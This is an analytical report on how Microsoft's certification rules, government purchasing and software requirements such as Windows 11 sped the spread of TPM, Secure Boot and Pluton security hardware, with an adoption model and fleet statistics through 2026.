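# How Platform-Owner and Procurement Mandates Speed the Adoption of Security Hardware

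## What a mandate changes, and how to measure its speed

Many computers contain security hardware, such as parts that guard cryptographic keys or check the software a machine loads at startup. These features have tended to exist for years before most machines had them. A device maker pays for a new part in every unit, but the buyer gets little from it until software relies on it, and software companies gain little by relying on a part that few machines contain. Owners also keep their machines for years, so even a popular feature spreads slowly.

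A mandate is a requirement that a device have a given security feature by a set date, with a penalty for noncompliance. The US National Security Agency's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) attributes the near-universal presence of Secure Boot to leading hardware and software vendors that jointly required it. The guide doesn't estimate how many machines would have had the feature anyway, so we can't tell how much the requirement sped up adoption.

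### The hardware

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security processor, or firmware (low-level code that runs before the operating system) doing the same job, that stores keys and records what software a machine started with. The record is made of hashes, short fingerprints that change whenever the underlying code changes. As the machine starts, each component computes the hash of the next one and sends it to the TPM. The TPM hashes it together with the value it already holds, so the final value depends on every step and their order. Software can then tie a secret to that value, as Microsoft's BitLocker disk encryption does. NSA's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (2024) explains that the TPM releases the disk key only on the right machine and only when the startup record matches the expected one. Some TPMs are separate chips on the motherboard, while others sit inside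 a larger chip or run as firmware on the main processor. Microsoft's *TPM recommendations* don't favor any of these designs, so a PC maker whose processors already include a TPM can comply at little extra cost.

Unlike a TPM, Secure Boot can block software. It is a firmware feature that lets a machine start only software signed with approved keys. The firmware holds a list of approved keys and hashes and a second list of revoked ones. It runs a startup program only if the program matches the approved list and does not match the revoked list. Most PCs leave the factory with Microsoft's keys on the approved list, and Microsoft signs only startup software that passes its tests. Owners can change the lists, but NSA notes that most are content with Microsoft's choices.

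Both features depend on whatever runs first. If an attacker replaces the code that computes the first hash, no later entry in the record can be trusted. The root of trust is the hardware and first code on a device that all later security checks rely on. Each stage then checks the next before handing over control, forming a chain of trust. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, an open design for data-center chips, puts the root of trust inside the chip that it protects. The rest of the chip must report the code and settings it starts with, and Caliptra stores those reports and signs them with keys derived from a secret unique to that chip. The root of trust is inside the chip because an attacker with reasonable skill and access to the circuit board can tamper with the wires to a separate security chip, while reaching inside the processor is much harder.

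Attestation is a signed statement from a device proving its identity and what software it is running. Another computer, the verifier, sends the device a challenge, and the device replies with its startup record, signed with a key that cannot leave the hardware. The verifier checks the signature, compares the record with known-good values and decides, for example, whether to let the device onto a network. The comparison is the weak point in practice, since in 2024 the NSA found that few vendors published the known-good values and that no finished product combined them with attestation to control network access in real time. Secure Boot cannot fill this gap alone, because it acts on the local machine and cannot prove its own state to another computer.

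### Fitted, enabled and used

A security feature is fitted when the device contains it, enabled when it is switched on, and used when software or an operator relies on it. A mandate can succeed at one of these three stages and do little at the next.

Retail PC motherboards, which people buy to build their own machines, show the gap between the first two stages. Most have a TPM available but ship with it off, according to Microsoft's *Enable TPM 2.0 on your PC*. NSA also warns administrators not to assume that a machine with a TPM, or even with BitLocker running, has Secure Boot on. PC Gamer's *Steam now lets you check if you have Secure Boot enabled* notes that Windows 11 requires a PC to be capable of Secure Boot but will start with it off.

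The gap between enabling the hardware and using it is even wider in some organizations. The US Department of Defense tells its branches to buy devices with TPMs, but according to NSA guidance, buying them is enough to comply, even if the TPMs are not used. In the accompanying press release, NSA (2024) added that some of the recommended uses may become requirements as the supporting technology matures.

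Measurements do not always separate the stages. Lansweeper, a company whose software inventories business computers, has checked large samples of them against the requirements of Windows 11. *Is Your Business Ready for Windows 11?* (Dochy, 2023) reported that 74.80% of the workstations passed the TPM test, just under 9% failed it, and 16.44% either had no compatible TPM or had one switched off. The 16.44% figure therefore combines computers that may need replacing with computers that may need only a quick settings change.

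Adoption can also be measured among new devices or among all devices in use. Shipment share is the fraction of new devices sold in a period that have the feature. The installed base is all devices in use at a given time. A mandate on new products affects shipment share at once, but it affects the installed base only as owners replace their devices. Microsoft began requiring TPM 2.0, the current version, on new PC models in July 2016. Five years later, only 52.55% of business workstations met the TPM 2.0 test, according to Lansweeper data reported in HotHardware's *New Survey Confirms Over Half Of Business PCs Can't Install Windows 11*.

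### Who can issue a mandate

Three kinds of organization have issued mandates for security hardware, and each has something different to withhold.

A platform owner is a company whose software or network other makers' devices must work with, such as Microsoft for PCs. Microsoft can deny a PC model its Windows certification, refuse to sign a company's startup software, or decline to support a new version of Windows on a machine that lacks a required feature. Few PC makers can do without Windows, so Microsoft can put this pressure on most of the market. Apple is an exception because it makes its own operating system. It accounted for 9.2% of PC shipments in 2025, according to Gartner (2026), a market research firm.

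A government buyer can enforce a mandate by withholding its own orders. This affects only the machines it buys, unless makers find it simpler to build one version for everybody. That is likely to happen to some extent with business computers. Microsoft notes that governments and regulated companies may insist on certified TPM parts, and that PC makers may then have to use only those parts across their commercial lines.

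Large private buyers also withhold orders, but a hyperscaler, a cloud company that buys servers and chips by the hundred thousand, can help design what it will later demand. CHIPS Alliance says Caliptra aims to define functions that the main chip of any device in a cloud platform must include.

Mandates can overlap, which makes it harder to measure the effect of any one of them. NSA credits the spread of TPMs both to government purchasing and to the requirements of operating system vendors. Anyone estimating the effect of the Pentagon's rule therefore has to compare actual adoption with what it would have been with Microsoft's rule but not the Pentagon's.

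### The adoption formula

A simple model makes these comparisons possible. It starts with a fleet of 1,000 machines, 30% of which have the feature. Each year owners replace 18% of the fleet, and 60% of the new machines have the feature. If the retired machines are typical of the fleet, the 180 retired in the first year include 54 with the feature, while the 180 new ones include 108. The fleet therefore gains 54 equipped machines, or 5.4 percentage points, that year. The yearly gain shrinks as the installed share rises, because more of the retired machines have the feature, and it reaches zero when the installed share equals the share among new shipments.

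Growth speeds this up. If the fleet expands, new machines replace the retired ones and also add to the total, so they make up a larger part of the fleet each year. The gap between installed share and shipment share then closes at a rate equal to retirement plus growth. Written as a formula, the installed share after t years is

S(t) = F − (F − S0)e^(−(r+g)t)

where S0 is the installed share at the start, F is the shipment share, r is the yearly retirement rate and g is the yearly growth rate of the fleet. The term e^(−(r+g)t) is the fraction of the original gap that remains. PC fleets are close to flat, so g matters little for them, though it matters a great deal for the fast-growing stock of AI chips.

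The mandate enters through F:

F = b + c(1 − b)

Here b is the baseline shipment share, the fraction of new devices that would have had the feature without the mandate, and c is the fraction of the remaining devices that the mandate binds. The second term therefore excludes devices that would have complied anyway. If a buyer purchases 5% of all PCs but every one of them would have had the feature anyway, c is zero. If makers also add the feature to models they sell to others, c can exceed the buyer's share of the market.

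The model assumes that r, g and F stay constant, and that owners retire machines with and without the feature at the same rate. Neither assumption is quite true. A popular feature gains shipment share without any mandate, so holding b fixed makes the baseline too slow and overstates the mandate's effect. The retirement assumption has a larger effect, discussed below with the data.

### How long PCs last

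Dividing yearly PC sales by the number of PCs in use gives an estimate of their retirement rate. Gartner counted 270.2 million PCs shipped in 2025. On an earnings call that November, Dell's chief operating officer, Jeffrey Clarke, put the installed base at roughly 1.5 billion, speaking from memory (Dell Technologies, 2025). These figures give a rate of 18% a year, or one replacement about every five and a half years. Ubrani and Bouchard (2026), at the research firm IDC, counted 284.7 million shipments, which would make the rate 19%. Sales in 2025 were unusually strong as Windows 10 neared the end of its support. With Gartner's 2024 total of 247.6 million, the rate falls to 16.5%. Strictly, the division gives the retirement rate plus the fleet's growth rate (r + g), which equals r if the fleet's size is flat.

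The rate r can also change. In February 2026, Gartner (2026) forecast that rising memory prices would lengthen PC lifetimes by 15% for businesses and 20% for consumers by the end of the year. That would lower r from 0.18 to between 0.15 and 0.16 and lengthen every period the formula gives by 15% to 20%.

### A worked example

This example is illustrative and doesn't describe any particular feature. It assumes that r is 0.18, g is zero, 30% of machines already have the feature, and the baseline shipment share F is 60%. A narrow mandate binds 5% of the remaining shipments, which raises F to 62%. A broad mandate binds seven-eighths of them, which raises F to 95%. The table gives the number of years from the day the mandate binds until the installed share reaches each target.

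| Target share of machines in use | No mandate (F = 60%) | Narrow mandate (F = 62%) | Broad mandate (F = 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 3.9 years | 3.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 50% | 6.1 years | 5.4 years | 2.0 years |
| 55% | 10.0 years | 8.4 years | 2.7 years |

Acceleration is the time saved against the baseline in reaching the same installed share. For a 55% target, the narrow mandate saves about a year and a half and the broad one a little over seven years. The time saved depends heavily on the target, so a claim that a mandate sped up adoption by some number of years means little unless it states the installed share. At 45%, the broad mandate saves only 2.4 years, because the market reaches that share fairly soon without a mandate. At 60% or more, the time saved can't be calculated, because a market with a fixed 60% shipment share never quite reaches an installed share that high.

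Lansweeper's yearly audits allow a rough check of the curve against real fleets. The measured TPM 2.0 share was 52.55% in 2021, about 65% in 2022 according to htxt.co.za, and 74.80% in 2023 according to Dochy, who attributed the rise to the steady replacement of old machines. If every new PC had a working TPM 2.0 from mid-2016 and no earlier machine did, the formula with r at 0.18 gives 59% after five years, somewhat above the measured share. That is unsurprising, since Microsoft's rule applied to new models and major hardware updates, and makers could keep selling older designs for a while. Over the next two years, the share rose faster than the formula allows. Starting from 52.55%, the formula predicts 67% by 2023 even if all new machines comply, nearly eight points too low.

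The most likely reason is that owners replace their oldest machines first, and those are the ones without the feature. An IDC paper on Microsoft's website, written nearly four years after the pandemic began, provides some evidence for this. In its survey, about a quarter of the average US company's PCs dated from before January 2020. If machines of every age had the same 18% chance of retirement each year, almost half would have been that old. A fixed working life of a little over five years fits the survey better. However, heavy buying in 2020 and 2021 also made fleets younger, and companies may replace PCs faster than households do. The Lansweeper samples also changed from year to year, and some owners may have switched on a TPM they already had.

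Replacing the oldest PCs first shortens adoption time more in the unaided market than under a mandate. If every PC lasted exactly five and a half years, the whole fleet would turn over in that time, and the example's unaided market would pass 55% before then instead of after ten years. The seven-year saving in the table is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a central estimate.

### Notice periods and machines already in use

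The formula measures time from the day the mandate becomes binding. Issuers usually announce a requirement well before that day because makers need time to redesign products and line up parts. A decision-maker's total wait for the feature is therefore this notice period plus the time on the curve.

In the example, a broad mandate with one year's notice brings the installed share to 55% about 3.3 years after its announcement. With two years' notice, it takes about 3.9 years. The extra year of notice adds only about 0.6 years because ordinary sales raise the installed share from 30% to 35% in the first year. But 40% of the machines sold that year still lack the feature, and many of them will be in use long after the deadline. Makers can shorten the delay by complying early. A rule that applies only to new models lengthens it, because F then rises over a product cycle instead of on a single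 day.

All of this concerns new devices, but a requirement can also apply to machines already in use. Adoption is then no longer limited by how quickly people replace their machines. Overclock3D's *Steam beta adds TPM and Secure Boot detection for PC gamers* gives the examples of *Battlefield 6* and *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7*, which will not start on a PC with Secure Boot off. A player whose machine has the feature can turn it on that evening. Suppose 70% of machines have the feature, 50% have it on, and half of the owners who have it off want the software enough to turn it on. The enabled share then rises from 50% to 60% in the time it takes people to change a setting, whereas the formula gives only a gradual increase.

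The Windows 11 upgrade shows how different the two speeds can be, although Windows 11 is an operating system rather than a chip. In September 2025, a month before Microsoft ended free support for Windows 10, Windows 11 was on 60.1% of business devices, up 26.3 percentage points since the start of the year, according to a later edition of *Is Your Business Ready for Windows 11?* (Dochy, 2025). Replacing 18% of devices a year would have added about eight points in that time, even if every new machine ran Windows 11. Some companies bought new computers earlier than planned, but much of the remaining gain probably came from upgrades to computers they already owned.

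The hardware already in place limits how far such a jump can go. Two months later, Dell Technologies estimated that about 500 million PCs could run Windows 11 but had not upgraded, and that another 500 million could not run it at all. A software deadline can prompt upgrades in the first group within months, but adoption in the second has to wait for new machines.

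## Microsoft's certification requirements for new PCs and servers

Microsoft's hardware certification program tests whether a PC or server model qualifies for the Windows logo. Microsoft has used the program to require Secure Boot on PCs, TPM 2.0 on new PC models, and later both on new servers. The table also includes two partial steps toward the TPM requirement.

| Requirement | Specification | Public by | Binding date | Machines covered |
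|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Boot on PCs | UEFI 2.3.1, 2011 | September 2011 | October 2012 | New PCs certified for Windows 8 |
| TPM 2.0, first step | Microsoft's TPM 2.0 profile, March 2012 | Unclear | October 2012, in practice | PCs with Connected Standby, a phone-like sleep mode |
| TPM 2.0, first general rule | As above | July 2013 | January 1, 2015 (withdrawn) | All new systems submitted for certification |
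| TPM 2.0, second general rule | International standard, June 2015 | May 2, 2016 | July 28, 2016 | New Windows 10 models and major updates |
| TPM 2.0 and Secure Boot on servers | As above | June 11, 2020 | January 1, 2021 | New server platforms |

The share of shipped machines that had the required hardware is much harder to find than the dates of the requirements. For most of these requirements, there seems to be no public figure for that share either before or after the requirement took effect.

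### How a model gets certified

Microsoft publishes a list of hardware requirements for each version of Windows. The Windows 8.1 edition, *Windows Hardware Certification Requirements for Client and Server Systems*, covers components from Bluetooth radios to volume buttons, and each requirement has its own enforcement date.

A manufacturer builds the machine from already certified parts, then runs Microsoft's test kit on the finished product. The kit detects which features the machine has. If all the required ones are present and pass their tests, Microsoft can certify the model. The kit also tests any optional features it finds, so even an optional TPM has to meet Microsoft's specification. This let Microsoft standardize TPMs years before requiring them.

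The testing itself is a small burden. Microsoft's *Secure Boot Logo Test* takes about ten minutes and is mostly automated. Microsoft has also relaxed its rules when makers object. In its *Windows Certification Newsletter* (2013), it exempted all-in-one PCs from a limit on startup time. Makers could use the exemption by including an ID number in a file with their submission.

A maker without certification loses the logo and the money that comes with it. Matthew Garrett, then a developer at the Linux company Red Hat, wrote on his blog, mjg59, that Microsoft gave incentives to PC makers in the logo program, and that competition was tight enough for makers to take every advantage. The value of the incentives is unclear. Microsoft's license contracts with PC makers are private and may have added other penalties. The penalty for leaving out Secure Boot was commercial rather than technical, since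 Windows 8 would run without it. Microsoft's *Secure Boot Overview* said that owners of older PCs could upgrade without the feature.

Signing put more pressure on component makers. Graphics and network cards contain code that runs during startup, and Secure Boot checks that code too, so card makers needed a signature that the firmware in their customers' PCs would accept.

### Secure Boot in 2012

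Secure Boot went from specification to requirement in less than two years. It is part of UEFI, the firmware standard that replaced BIOS, and needs version 2.3.1 or later. In September 2011, Microsoft employee Mangefeste wrote in *Protecting the pre-OS environment with UEFI* that Microsoft would use certification to ensure that Windows 8 PCs shipped with Secure Boot turned on. PC makers had about 13 months' notice before Windows 8 went on sale in October 2012.

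Thirteen months was probably enough because makers had already done part of the work. According to Intel slides from 2011, more than half of new x86 machines worldwide had UEFI. Few of them can have had Secure Boot in the form Microsoft wanted, because the specification was so new. But once a maker had moved to UEFI, adding Secure Boot required newer firmware and a set of keys, with no extra chip.

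Intel's figure is a baseline for UEFI. There seems to be none for Secure Boot itself, but it would probably have been low. Secure Boot can't start Windows unless the firmware holds a key that matches the signature on Windows, so someone had to coordinate keys and signatures across the industry. In theory, each PC maker could have signed its own copies of Windows, but Garrett pointed out in another post on mjg59 that customers would then have been unable to install a boxed copy. Putting a single Microsoft key in every PC avoided this problem, and certification was a convenient way to do it.

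Microsoft required makers to include Secure Boot and to ship PCs with it turned on and with Microsoft's certificate on the approved list. The firmware was not allowed to offer to start a program that had failed the check, and software was not allowed to turn Secure Boot off. However, if a business or government customer asked, makers could ship PCs with an older operating system and the BIOS compatibility mode on. Secure Boot can't run in that mode, so some business PCs probably left the factory with it installed but off.

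According to Microsoft, all new PCs with the Windows 8 logo had Secure Boot. The share of PCs shipped with Secure Boot after 2012 was therefore at least as high as the share shipped with the logo, but neither figure seems to be public.

### The dispute over other operating systems

Garrett mainly worried that the rule could keep Linux, a free operating system, off new PCs. Firmware that held only Microsoft's and the PC maker's keys would not start an ordinary copy of Linux.

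Mangefeste replied that Secure Boot was part of the UEFI standard, not Windows, and that Microsoft did not control how firmware treated other operating systems. He said PC makers could choose which keys to install and whether to let owners turn Secure Boot off. As an example, he showed the firmware menu of a Samsung tablet that Microsoft had given to developers. The menu included an option to turn Secure Boot off.

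Garrett answered that this left owners dependent on the PC makers. Certification did not require a way to turn off Secure Boot or any keys besides Microsoft's, and hardware companies had already told him and his colleagues that some machines would not let owners turn it off. Microsoft had well over 90% of the desktop market, so PC makers had little reason to put much effort into supporting anyone else.

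Under the rules in Microsoft's *Secure Boot*, makers of PCs with x86 processors, the type that Intel and AMD make, soon had to let owners add their own signatures and turn the feature off completely. On devices with ARM processors, the type used in most phones, Microsoft forbade makers to offer either option. So Garrett's warning proved correct for Windows tablets with ARM processors.

Garrett did not think an off switch was enough, even on ordinary PCs. He argued on mjg59 in January 2012 that people were used to installing Linux by putting a CD in the drive, and that asking them to change firmware settings first would restrict Linux to more skilled users.

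The eventual solution was for Microsoft to sign startup software for Linux. Linux Magazine's *Red Hat Will Address Secure Boot Issue in Fedora 18* reported that developers would pay the certificate company Verisign a one-time fee of $99 for as many signatures as they needed. Fedora, the community version of Linux that Red Hat sponsors, needed Microsoft to sign only one small program, called shim. The firmware finds Microsoft's signature on shim and starts it. Shim uses a built-in Fedora key to check the main startup program, which checks the Linux kernel in the same way. Fedora can therefore update most of its software without asking Microsoft for a new signature.

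The arrangement came with restrictions. An attacker might use a signed copy of Linux to start a tampered copy of Windows, and Microsoft could respond by revoking Fedora's signature. Fedora Project's *UEFI Secure Boot* describes how Fedora reduced this risk by having the kernel refuse unsigned modules and limit some startup settings. Red Hat accepted these terms, and Red Hat's *UEFI Secure Boot* called the signing arrangement a good-faith initiative. Smaller projects had to wait longer for a general solution. Hansen Partnership's *Linux Foundation Secure Boot System Released* announced the Linux Foundation's signed loader in February 2013, more than three months after Windows 8 came out.

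Linux therefore stayed available on ordinary PCs, though its distributors now relied on a competitor's signature. An off switch and a signing service cost PC makers very little, and Microsoft kept to its original date for the requirement despite the dispute.

### The TPM 2.0 date that slipped

The TPM requirement drew less public opposition than Secure Boot but took much longer. IBM introduced such security chips in 1999, and for years manufacturers put them only in business PCs. Spooner (2005) reports in *Chip-Based Security Finds New IT Niches* that Dell, HP, Lenovo and others sold business models with TPMs by 2005, but that hard-to-use software was holding back consumer versions.

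Microsoft first required TPM 2.0 only in PCs with Connected Standby, a narrow class of devices that stay on the network while asleep. Enforcement formally began on March 1, 2012, but it had little effect until Windows 8 went on sale that October.

Microsoft next planned to extend the requirement to all PCs. In July 2013, PC Perspective's *New hardware certification requirements for Windows 8.1 coming in 2014 and 2015* (2013) reported that certified PCs would need TPM 2.0 by 2015. According to a copy of Microsoft's text on the TechPowerUp forum, the rule would cover new systems that makers submitted after January 1, 2015. Microsoft confirmed the plan a month later in *Security enhancements in Windows 8.1 help keep your data secure* (2013). TPMs had been optional on consumer machines until then, and Microsoft wanted IT departments to be able to trust the personal devices that employees brought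 to work.

Microsoft later updated the Windows 8.1 requirements to make TPM 2.0 optional again, except on Connected Standby devices. Its stated reason was to give makers more flexibility in designing and differentiating their products in 2014. The general rule took effect on July 28, 2016, about 19 months after the original date.

It is hard to say what caused the delay, because Microsoft's stated reason fits several explanations. The original notice period was about 17 months, longer than for Secure Boot, but this time some makers may have needed new parts. TPM 2.0 also did not become an international standard until June 2015, five months after the date Microsoft first chose. Or makers of cheap PCs may have objected to the cost.

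The slip also makes the notice period for the 2016 rule easy to misread. Makers had about three years to prepare, because they had known since July 2013 that Microsoft wanted TPM 2.0 in every PC. The rule itself was public by May 2, 2016, when *Windows 10 Devices Require TPM 2.0* (Cherry, 2016) described it, only 12 weeks before it took effect. Those 12 weeks would be a poor guide to how quickly a wholly new hardware requirement could take effect.

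### How firmware TPMs made compliance cheap

A separate TPM chip adds the cost of another part to every motherboard. By 2005, suppliers were already cutting this cost by building TPMs into other components. Spooner reported that Gateway and HP used a network chip with a TPM inside, and that the analyst Roger Kay expected Intel to eventually build TPMs into its chipsets.

Intel and AMD later offered the TPM as firmware. Intel calls its version Platform Trust Technology, and AMD calls its version fTPM. The firmware runs in a protected part of the processor or chipset that the operating system cannot access. Windows sends it the same commands it would send to a separate chip. If the processor supports this, the PC maker only has to include the firmware and turn it on.

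Microsoft's rules allowed this approach from the start. The Windows 8 requirements accepted a TPM without its own isolated cryptographic processor if the main processor had a protected mode with higher privileges than normal software. The 2016 rule also accepted TPMs with or without an isolated processor. Two processor companies could therefore do most of the engineering for the whole PC industry.

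A separate chip still has the advantage that a PC maker can evaluate and certify it apart from the rest of the machine. For most consumer PCs, that was probably not worth the price of another part.

### What the 2016 rule covered

TechRadar's *Microsoft has a clever plan to secure Windows 10 devices* quoted Microsoft's early wording, which required TPM 2.0 in "all shipping devices for Windows 10". The rule Microsoft later published covered only new models and major updates, such as a new processor or graphics card, so unchanged older models could stay on sale.

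The adoption formula can estimate the difference, starting as in the earlier worked example with the feature in 30% of PCs in use and 60% of new ones. A rule that covers every new PC brings the installed share to 51% after two years. If the rule covers only new models, and makers replace their models at a steady pace over those two years, the share reaches only 45% and takes another seven months to get to 51%. These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that the narrower wording delayed adoption by months rather than years.

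According to TechRepublic's *Windows 11*, the rule also did not apply in China until 2018 and exempted special-purpose commercial systems and custom orders. Microsoft left TPMs optional for Windows 10 IoT Core, which runs on small developer boards.

The 2016 rule required makers to ship devices with TPM 2.0 on by default, whereas Microsoft had only recommended this for the older TPM 1.2. The default setting matters because few owners ever open their firmware settings. The rule applied to complete devices, which may be why so many motherboards sold on their own still came with the TPM off.

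### How many new PCs had a TPM

Many business PCs had TPMs well before 2016, partly because of buyers such as the Pentagon. In 2005, IDC forecast that yearly TPM shipments would rise from about 20 million to over 250 million by 2010. It is unclear whether they did. In December 2012, the Trusted Computing Group (2012), which maintains the standard, said TPMs were in "hundreds of millions of endpoints", but that figure is cumulative and includes servers and other devices.

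The evidence for 2016 is also vague. CIO's *Microsoft makes Windows 10 hardware change for PC security* (2016) reported that many new PCs, except cheap ones, already had TPM 2.0. TechRadar said TPMs of any version were less common on consumer machines. Neither gave a percentage, but both suggest that the rule made the most difference to cheaper consumer PCs and much less to business ones.

Sales of TPM chips probably understate how many PCs have a TPM. ABI Research's *Stagnant Demand for Trusted Platform Modules in the PC Client Market* (2024) forecast 199 million shipments in 2028 after growth of 5% a year, which implies about 156 million in 2023. That is far below the roughly 250 million PCs sold in a typical recent year, even though the total includes TPMs for printers and servers, probably because ABI counted chips and left out firmware TPMs.

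Lansweeper's 2021 figure of 52.55% for business workstations gives another way to estimate the shipment share. If no PCs had TPM 2.0 before the rule, and owners retire PCs of all ages at the same annual rate of 18%, about 89% of the PCs sold in the five years after the rule must have had a TPM 2.0 that was switched on. If every PC instead lasts exactly five and a half years, the share is only 58%. This range is too wide to show how much the rule raised the shipment share.

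### Servers in 2021

Microsoft was slower to require Secure Boot and TPMs on servers than on PCs. Its Windows 8.1-era rules let servers ship with Secure Boot disabled or absent, and TPMs were still optional for most uses of Windows Server 2016.

That changed on June 11, 2020, when Microsoft announced that new server platforms reaching the market after January 1, 2021 would need TPM 2.0 installed and turned on. Secure Boot would also have to be on by default if the server came with the next major version of Windows Server already installed. Older platforms could stay on sale, and Microsoft offered an extra label for those that met the new standard. Redmondmag's *Microsoft To Require TPM 2.0 and Secure Boot in New Windows Server* (2020) gave the same January start but reported that the requirements would apply to all Windows Server hardware sold.

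Makers had less than seven months' notice, but they had little to redesign. Microsoft described the necessary hardware as "pervasive" on x64 servers, though still optional. It gave no percentage, and shipment shares for the period after the rule don't seem to be available. If the description is right, the rule could have done little to speed up the hardware's installation. Its main effect would have been to change default settings, and it would also have spared customers from having to specify the features in their requests to suppliers.

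### Pluton

Pluton is a security processor that Microsoft designed to be built into a PC's main processor. It can act as the machine's TPM, and its firmware updates come directly from Microsoft. Microsoft announced it with its chip partners in 2020, and AMD's Ryzen 6000 series was the first to include it (Sakib, 2025, *Understanding the Microsoft Pluton security processor*).

For the first few years, Pluton was optional and depended on the choice of processor. In 2024, Microsoft announced that Pluton would be on by default in all Copilot+ PCs, which are new Windows machines built for AI features. By then AMD, Intel and Qualcomm all had processors that supported it. Microsoft had also started its TPM 2.0 requirement with one class of new devices, those with Connected Standby. It extended that requirement to PCs in general just under four years later, but it may not have planned the same for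 Pluton.

Sakib gives no shipment figures, so the effect of the 2024 change is hard to measure. Even when Pluton is on by default, Windows may not use it for everything a TPM does, because PC makers can still install a separate TPM alongside it to protect the disk encryption keys. Microsoft planned an update that would let Windows and other software store keys in Pluton on those machines too.

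## Software requirements that reach machines already in use

Microsoft's certification rules affect only PCs that makers have yet to ship. Software companies can reach PCs that people already own with programs that won't install or start unless a security feature is present or switched on. Owners can then switch on hardware they already have, buy a new machine, stay on older software, or do without the program.

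How quickly this kind of requirement takes effect depends on how many machines already have the hardware and how much people want the software. Windows 11 and the game *Battlefield 6* differ a lot in both respects.

### Windows 11 and the Windows 10 deadline

Microsoft released Windows 11 on October 5, 2021. BornCity's *Lansweeper Windows 11 Readyness-Test* (2022) lists the processor, memory, TPM and Secure Boot as the reasons older PCs did not qualify. A PC needs a working TPM 2.0, but Secure Boot only has to be available. Many PCs could meet the TPM requirement because Microsoft's 2016 certification rule had already required TPM 2.0 in new models.

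At first, owners lost little by staying on Windows 10. On November 1, 2021, only 0.2% of business PCs ran Windows 11, according to Lansweeper data reported by My TechDecisions. More ran Windows 7 (5.98%) and Windows XP (2.62%), though Microsoft had largely stopped fixing security flaws in both.

The main penalty came four years later, on October 14, 2025, when Microsoft ended free support for Windows 10. Microsoft's *MC1172447* (2025), a notice to administrators, described that month's security update as the final one. Owners had about four years' notice, since Microsoft had promised in 2021 to support Windows 10 until that month.

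Microsoft then softened the penalty for consumers twice. It had planned to charge them for further security updates, but instead offered a free year to those who enrolled (Particle.news, 2025, *Microsoft Extends Free Windows 10 Security Updates to October 2026*). In June 2026, it added another year, to October 12, 2027 (Bowden, 2026, *Microsoft extends Windows 10 extended security updates program amid RAMpocalypse*). *Microsoft Moved the Windows 10 Deadline in a Footnote* (Bissett, 2026) reports that the company announced the change in an editor's note on an existing blog post. The extension came as a memory shortage was pushing up PC prices (James, 2026, *Microsoft extends free Windows 10 security updates for a second year*).

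Organizations have to pay for the extra updates. *Users are finally switching over to Windows 11* (Hale, 2026) gives their rising yearly cost as the main reason for recent upgrades.

### How many TPMs were switched off

This kind of requirement is easiest to meet when a machine already has a TPM that is switched off, because the owner only has to change a setting. Lansweeper's 2021 audit covered about 30 million devices in 60,000 organizations. BetaNews' *Over half of enterprise workstations can't run Windows 11* reported that about half of the workstations passed the TPM test. Another 19% failed, probably because many had the older TPM 1.2, and 28% either had no compatible TPM or had one switched off.

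So at most 28% of the workstations had a suitable TPM that was disabled, and the true figure could be much lower. In the 2022 audit, about 65% of workstations passed, so at most 35% had a disabled TPM 2.0. By 2023, the share with a missing or disabled TPM had fallen to the 16.44% given earlier. No public audit seems to count disabled TPMs separately.

Switching on a TPM also wasn't enough for many of these PCs. In the 2021 audit, 55.6% of workstations had a processor missing from Microsoft's supported list, according to Neowin's *Huge survey of professional PCs shows majority just aren't ready for Windows*. The processor list excluded more machines in Lansweeper's sample than the TPM requirement did, although PC Gamer's *6 months after Windows 10 was put to pasture* (2026) attributes much of the slow adoption to the TPM requirement.

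An owner can't fix an unsupported processor in the firmware settings. The share of workstations that didn't qualify for the upgrade fell from over 42% in 2022 to 32% in 2023, according to Lansweeper. Most of that drop probably came from companies replacing old PCs.

### How quickly people moved to Windows 11

Two public measures track the upgrade over several years. Valve, which runs the PC game store Steam, surveys its users every month. StatCounter, a web analytics company, uses website visits to estimate the share of Windows PCs running each version. The percentages in the Steam column below are slightly lower than they would be for Windows users alone because they include Linux and macOS users.

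| Month | Windows 11 on Steam | Windows 11 on StatCounter |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | – | 26.14% |
| December 2023 | 41.95% | – |
| October 2024 | – | 35.5% |
| December 2024 | 54.96% | – |
| October 2025 | 63.57% | just over 55% |
| December 2025 | 70.83%, later about 66.6% | – |
| January 2026 | 66.71% | 62.42% |
| February 2026 | – | 72.78% |
| April 2026 | 67.74% | – |
| June 2026 | 70.44% | 69.89% |
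| October 2026 | 72.51% | over 70% |
| November 2026 | 73.2% | – |

The Steam figures for April 2026 and the three Decembers come from GameLuster's *Valve Says 67.74% of Steam Users Are Now on Windows 11* (2026). Valve seems to have revised the last December figure. Neowin's *Valve* (2026) gave 66.71% for January, up 0.11 points, which implies about 66.6% for December instead of 70.83%. The October 2025 figure is the 65.59% that Neowin's *Windows 11 reaches new all-time high on Steam, climbing over 65%* (2025) reported for November, minus that month's 2.02-point rise.

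Windows Central's *Windows 11 hits a new PC gaming milestone on Steam* (2026) reports the June result. 2game.info's *Steamの11月の調査でLinuxが4.18% SteamOSは約2.8倍に* (2026) reports that 78.20% of Windows users in Steam's November 2026 survey had Windows 11. Windows users made up 93.57% of all users, so Windows 11's overall share was about 73.2%.

Steam's users are gamers, who probably own newer PCs than most people, and they choose whether to take part in its survey. The mix of respondents can also change suddenly. Windows Central's *Windows 10 is losing Steam gamers*, which reports the October 2026 figure, attributes the previous month's odd results to an influx of Chinese players.

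StatCounter's data is noisy too. Its share for Windows 11 rose by more than ten points in February 2026, according to Windows Report's *Windows 11 Market Share Explodes to 72.78% in February 2026* (2026). GameLuster noted that the Steam survey swung about ten points toward Windows 10 in the same month. Real upgrades can't explain both, so changes over a year or more are a better guide than monthly ones.

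Over those longer periods, Steam data show no obvious jump in Windows 11 adoption around the deadline. The share of users without Windows 11 shrank by 22% to 25% a year from December 2023 to November 2026, both before and after support ended. That is somewhat faster than the 18% yearly replacement rate estimated earlier, so some gamers probably upgraded PCs they already had.

In StatCounter's figures, Windows 11's share grew faster as the deadline approached. *Windows 11 Made Modest Usage Share Gains in October* put it at 26.14% in October 2023, and TweakTown's *Windows 11 steals market share from world's most popular OS* put it at 35.5% a year later. By October 2025, it had passed 55%, according to Novyny.LIVE's *Windows 10 is falling behind* (2025). The share rose about nine points in the first year and about twenty in the second, despite a brief reversal in August 2025, described in heise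 online's *Windows 10 market share rises despite end of support*. Businesses moved even faster, with a 26-point rise in Dochy's 2025 data.

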